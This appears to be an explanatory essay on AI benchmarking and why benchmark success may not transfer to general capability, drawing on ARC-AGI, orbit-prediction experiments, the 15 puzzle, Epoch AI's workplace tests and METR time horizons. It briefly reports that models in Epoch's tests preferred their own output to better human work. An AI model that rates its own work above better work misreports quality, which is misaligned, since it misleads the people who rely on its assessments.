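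One objection is that a definition alone wouldn't prove much about a student either, so the researchers tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements about examples. They found only a modest improvement. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that gets 90% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

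Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't give scores for a human comparison group. This gap matters for the psychology questions, which used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts in behavioural science labelled the posts, and an ordinary reader who understands the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with some of the labels.

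The researchers also had each model produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. The last two write out their reasoning before answering, which may be why they are more consistent. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, failed 36%. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these failure rates are probably out of date, but the argument about keystones still applies to the newer models.

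### Predicting orbits without gravity

Two of the same researchers helped run a test with a much clearer standard of understanding. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

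Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions fit the data exactly. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the true forces. A model that already represented gravity should need only a few examples to predict the forces well, but this model predicted them poorly.

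Next, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law the model's predictions followed. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so it did not depend on distance. When they gave a simple algorithm the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

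Researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the forces at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Multiplying each number by the planet's squared distance from the sun would have given the same result all ten times. Most of the models' predictions were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems.

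*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the small transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. When training starts, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than those for two random words. Even after training, the model represented space only imprecisely, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate the force.

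Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead. They added small random errors to the positions during training, because without them the model's mistakes built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They then checked how accurately they could read the shape of the ellipse, or the force, from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions the network could use | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
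| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The next position is then approximately

current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration comes from the force. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

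So a transformer can learn either method, and its design affects which one it learns. But Liu's team made the problem easier by always giving the sun the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depends only on its position. They also measured what was present inside the network, which doesn't show that the network could use the force in a new task.

Kepler also predicted orbits without knowing Newton's law, so the original model's ability to do this is not especially inhuman. Its near-perfect score does not show that it knew more physics than Kepler did.

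### The easiest puzzle

Aatish Bhatia's *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026) gives an example that is harder to excuse. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions that a conventional algorithm produced for random starting boards.

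The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the moves that the algorithm would have made. It can't have memorised the moves, since there are over ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

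Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would probably include no easy ones. However, every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from solved. The model nearly always gets that last move right after a long series of others, but it fails when the same board comes at the start.

This failure looks absurd because people usually learn the easy cases first. A developer could presumably fix it by adding some easy boards to the training data. Large language models train on far more varied material, so they are less likely to have such an obvious gap, but they can have less obvious ones. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". KataGo, a much stronger system, has a similar gap because it fails to recognize certain rings of stones.

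### Epoch AI's own work

The leading models of late 2026 are uneven too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model also set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but scored 164 on the software part, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

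Epoch AI has also tested models on work its own staff do. In its first large round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, November 2026) reports on six recent models, including the two in its title. On every task, all six fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on the benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by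 people.

People tend to assume that anyone who could solve the hardest FrontierMath problems would probably also notice which result in a short research article mattered most. The transfer assumption is that the same holds for machines.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real tasks also require a worker to gather context and use several tools.

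Epoch AI's result also has limits. It comes from one small organisation, whose staff set the standard and know its preferences well. A capable new employee might also miss that standard at first. The standard is a pass mark, so a model can improve a great deal without passing any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

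### Unfamiliar methods that work

Even so, Millière and Rathkopf were right to warn against dismissing a method because it is unlike a person's. The trigonometry paper's method of adding with dials is sound, though schools don't teach it. Claude's last-digit feature works in journal citations and also in tables of astronomical observations, where the model adds a duration to a starting time. People expect this kind of generality from someone who can add.

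The orbit experiments show even more clearly why a method shouldn't be preferred just because it looks more sophisticated. Liu's ellipse-fitting network made smaller errors than the one that represented forces, especially many steps ahead, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. The ellipse-fitting network is the better choice for someone who only needs to know where a planet will be, but the force-based network is probably better for predicting what happens when a second star passes by, since the orbit would no longer be an ellipse.

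Some newer models also do well on unfamiliar tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. A weakness in a 2024 model is poor evidence of the same weakness in a late-2026 model, even if both use methods that no person would.

### Telling the two apart

Changing the problem is the easiest way to find out whether a method is general. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Melanie Mitchell, mentions a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with a hoof, but he was responding to tiny movements of the person asking. He failed when that person didn't know the answer, which wouldn't have mattered if he could add.

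Changing the problem is a better test of ability than asking more questions of the same kind. There was only about a one in a thousand chance that any of Bhatia's 3,000 random boards would be within 20 moves of the solution. He found the failure by deliberately trying an easy board. It can be hard to know what to change, and finding the ring attack on KataGo took a second program trained for that purpose.

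Transfer tasks test whether a system can use what it has learned for something else. Vafa's team ran such tests with the board game Othello as well as with orbits. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves, and was then trained briefly on a new question, identified which colour had more pieces on the board with 95.6% accuracy. One without the earlier training reached 75.4%. So the first transformer had learned something useful about the board, although the team's other tests suggested that it often treated different positions as the same if they allowed the same moves. Failure at a transfer task is harder to interpret, because the cause may simply be how a researcher encoded the coordinates.

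Inspecting a model's internals can show how it gets an answer, but finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In Liu's network with 100 past positions, researchers could read the force with an R² of about 0.9, but the ellipse fitted the network's activity far better. A team that looked only for the force might have concluded that the network had discovered gravity. The stronger test is to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes as predicted, as Anthropic's researchers did when they turned 1995 into 1998.

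That kind of work took a few hours of human effort per prompt in 2025, even for prompts of only tens of words. By comparison, a typical result in OpenAI's October mathematics release took at least a million tokens. Outsiders usually can't inspect the leading companies' models, so they have to test those models with altered problems and transfer tasks.

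## How tests should be designed when machines work differently

Psychologists can use a short test to predict how well someone will do at quite different work, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. This may not be true of machines, as these invented scores illustrate.

| Person | Puzzles | Report writing | Model | Puzzles | Report writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
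| 1 | 40 | 45 | A | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | B | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | C | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 | D | 80 | 45 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | E | 90 | 50 |

Among the people, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. A line fitted to their results predicts that someone who scores 90 on the puzzles will score about 83 on report writing. Model E scores 90 on the puzzles but only 50 on report writing. Among the models the correlation is −0.1, so puzzle scores hardly help predict how well they write reports. The puzzles therefore have construct validity as a test of general ability in people, but not in these models.

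In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) explains why this can happen. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that also works for many other tasks. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers or from millions of practice games, and neither necessarily helps it do anything else.

Two real models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Different test settings may explain part of that gap.

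### Misjudging failures and successes

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, which means holding machines to human standards without good reason. One is auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test for it, when something incidental may have caused the failure. For example, researchers found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, in sentences like "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old." But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

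In a more recent example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair because every customer could use them and OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test.

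Some help given to a model during a test supplies the skill instead of revealing it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes software from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had built such software around three of the public games, so much of the strategy probably came from the researchers. Software that reveals a model's existing skill should also help in games the software's developers have never seen.

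Researchers can find it hard to agree on which demands of a test are incidental. Models solve many letter puzzles, such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, but they do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letters, which the models did badly. People have to count too, but they find it easy and can look back at the alphabet.

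The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a success because the method isn't human. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The fact that few people would play this way is no reason to deny that Astra had understood the game. There would be a better reason if its method had failed when the rules changed, but Astra used similar notes in games with quite different rules.

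*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that people and machines may perform differently because of how researchers test them, not because they differ in competence. His argument also applies when a test puts people at a disadvantage. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and it wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze and to predict where guards would walk, while the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad.

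A fair test gives people and machines what each normally needs to show the ability, even if their conditions differ. The software that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning treated every model alike, but human players remember their plans from one move to the next. Someone has to judge what people and machines each need before a test can be fair to both.

### Chollet's theory and his puzzles

Chollet argued in 2019 that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. To compare a person with a machine, a tester should give them tasks that are new to both and require only knowledge they share.

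Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to do this. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey square, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. The puzzles use no words and require only knowledge that he considers close to innate, such as object persistence, counting to about ten, and symmetry. Each of the 1,000 puzzles is unique, and he kept 200 of them private.

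Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning method could make progress on ARC. He also claimed that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. These would include tasks that normally require fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

His evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at all kinds of mental work. His own argument about chess implies that this correlation need not hold for a machine, so he was making the transfer assumption himself. He also argued that an ARC solver would start from the same basic knowledge as people and so should be able to learn similar things. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's unfulfilled hope that progress in chess would lead to progress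 in other abilities.

### How the scores rose

| Date | Version | Method | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1 | Search through combinations of hand-written grid operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering | 75.7% |
| 2025 | 2 | Test-time training and artificial practice puzzles | 24% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Leading language models | 0.5% or less |
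| November 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| December 2026 | 2 | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry | 91.25% |

These scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. Test-time training adjusts a network on each new puzzle's examples before the network answers. o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet noted in his announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), that GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Chen's score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with a top score of 24% the year before.

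ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of the first version but uses harder rules, often several in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 in the first version.

A year later ARC Prize gave up the format, partly because it suspected that developers were training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In 2019 Chollet had wanted a benchmark that nobody could practise for, but a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, millions of times over. As evidence, ARC Prize cited reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

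The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones. The fewer moves a player needs, the higher the score, which for each level is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²,

where the human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more.

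At launch, ARC Prize reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that AI scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, whereas the AI figure comes from a scoring formula. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by that formula.

By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored 98.5% on the first version, 94% to 96% on the second, and 98% to 100% on the third.

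### What the results say about the theory

Chollet was right that just training language models on more text would not solve ARC. Models that don't reason at run time still did badly on the first version in March 2026, according to ARC Prize. Scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, and AI became much more useful for programming over the following year, so the puzzles did detect an important change early.

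His expectations about the method were less accurate. He suggested developing a special programming language for grid rules and searching for short programs in it, and he thought designing this language was critical to progress towards general AI. The entry that won in 2020 used a somewhat similar method and scored only 20%. General-purpose language models later scored much higher.

The claim that an ARC solver would be broadly capable was the least accurate. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public training puzzles in the first version of ARC. The same models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, even though its games assume the same basic knowledge as those puzzles.

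Beger and colleagues also tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in other ways, much as researchers studying Potemkin understanding had done earlier. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. Five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

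Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an 80% chance on each test would pass all five only 33% of the time if the results were independent. Beger and colleagues also ran most models at low reasoning effort. They didn't give the five tests to a group of people, so we don't know how far human scores would drop. The change in ranking is harder to attribute to these factors. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer of the original puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often.

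*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The launch results for ARC-AGI-3 support that concern about the first version of ARC. The concern is weaker for a model like Astra that does well on both the grids and the games, but the games are still small, colourful puzzles from the same designers.

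These results don't refute Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the scores don't fully measure what he defined. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 does count moves, and Astra needed fewer than people did. But ARC Prize paid about $19,000 to run Astra on 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while people received about $13 per attempt. Counting moves also leaves out a model's practice before the test, which Chollet said a fair comparison must account for, and outsiders can't check what was in Astra's training data.

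### Measuring machines in human hours

METR measures a model's time horizon in human working time. It fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, its 80% time horizon is one hour and its 50% time horizon is four hours.

Measuring AI by how long the tasks it can do take people gives a result that is easy to interpret as work people no longer have to do, and within programming it has given forecasters a useful trend. But the measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which is a mild form of the difficulty assumption. That is roughly true of programming, presumably because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. It isn't true of arithmetic, since multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes and a pocket-sized computer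 does it instantly.

The result also depends on which people METR times. If a programmer who knows the code needs one hour for a repair and a newcomer needs five, a model that can barely complete the repair has a time horizon of either one hour or five. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to give the work to its own experienced staff.

A time horizon measured in one field may not apply in another. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. But when ARC-AGI-3 launched a month earlier, the best model score was 0.5%, on games that successful players finished in about eight minutes. The harsh scoring and the deleted reasoning exaggerate the contrast, but it would still have been wrong to describe that spring's models as able to do most things that take a person an hour.

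Human time also can't serve as the unit when machines do something no person has done. For example, there was no human time to compare with Claude's on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Human-like answers or good results

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level AI, which gets as many answers right as people do, from human-like AI, which also resembles people in its mistakes, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. They argue that tests of human-likeness should use data from actual people, and that many tests don't.

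Researchers took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Its official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Some participants may have answered carelessly, but they agreed with the official answers 88% of the time on simple ethical questions, so carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement.

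For questions on which people disagree, Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to record the distribution of their answers. Suppose 70 people out of 100 find a remark ironic and 30 don't. A model that always answers "ironic" gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark, but a company using it to simulate 100 customers would be wrong about 30 of them. Tests of human-likeness also suit AI that has to work closely with people, because people can more easily predict a partner that makes familiar mistakes.

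They are the wrong tests for mathematics or predicting the shapes of proteins, where Ying and colleagues say that copying human errors may even be counterproductive. It makes more sense to measure only results in these fields. Chollet agrees that skill at a task is the right measure when people only want the system to do that task exactly as specified. For example, someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a proof that passes a proof checker, however the machine found it.

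Past results are not enough to judge a system when conditions will change. Waymo's crash record is the right measure for comparing injuries on roads like those its cars already drive on. It can't show whether the cars will recognise the next closed freeway, so a regulator also has to test them in unfamiliar situations. Those tests should check that the cars stop safely, whether or not they recognise the closure as a person would.

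### Rules for designing tests

Anyone who wants to use a benchmark to predict other abilities should first check that it predicts them in machines. Chollet recommended measuring how success on a benchmark relates to success at a range of real tasks. That means testing many models on both the benchmark and the tasks, and repeating the comparison as new kinds of model appear. Epoch AI has made a small start by comparing benchmark scores with its own staff's work.

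Designers should also test the same skill in different ways. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. The model failed at least one question in 25.5% of trials when asked one question of each kind, and in 20.2% when asked five questions of a single kind. The difference is modest and comes from one model, but varying the questions required no extra questions.

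The choice of wrong answers also affects a test's results. On the 50 new puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of mistakes that people had made or designed, but at most 23% of mistakes that came from randomly damaging the program for the rule. A test with only the random mistakes would have made the models look much better at recognising a rule.

Most scored questions should stay private, and they should differ from the published ones in more than their details. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas its predecessor had about ten public puzzles for every private one. This design makes practice on the public games less useful, though developers can still train on games of the same general type.

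Scores should be reported with the settings and the cost. On the same private games and with the same software, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize selected, and more effort didn't always raise the score. ARC Prize now publishes one result with its standard software and another with the memory features that each developer provides. The first is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the second for predicting what customers will be able to do.

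If a benchmark claims to compare AI with people, ordinary people should take it under conditions that suit them, and the same formula should score both. Reporting the full range of human scores would also help, because a model can beat the median person and still be far behind the specialist whose job it is expected to do.
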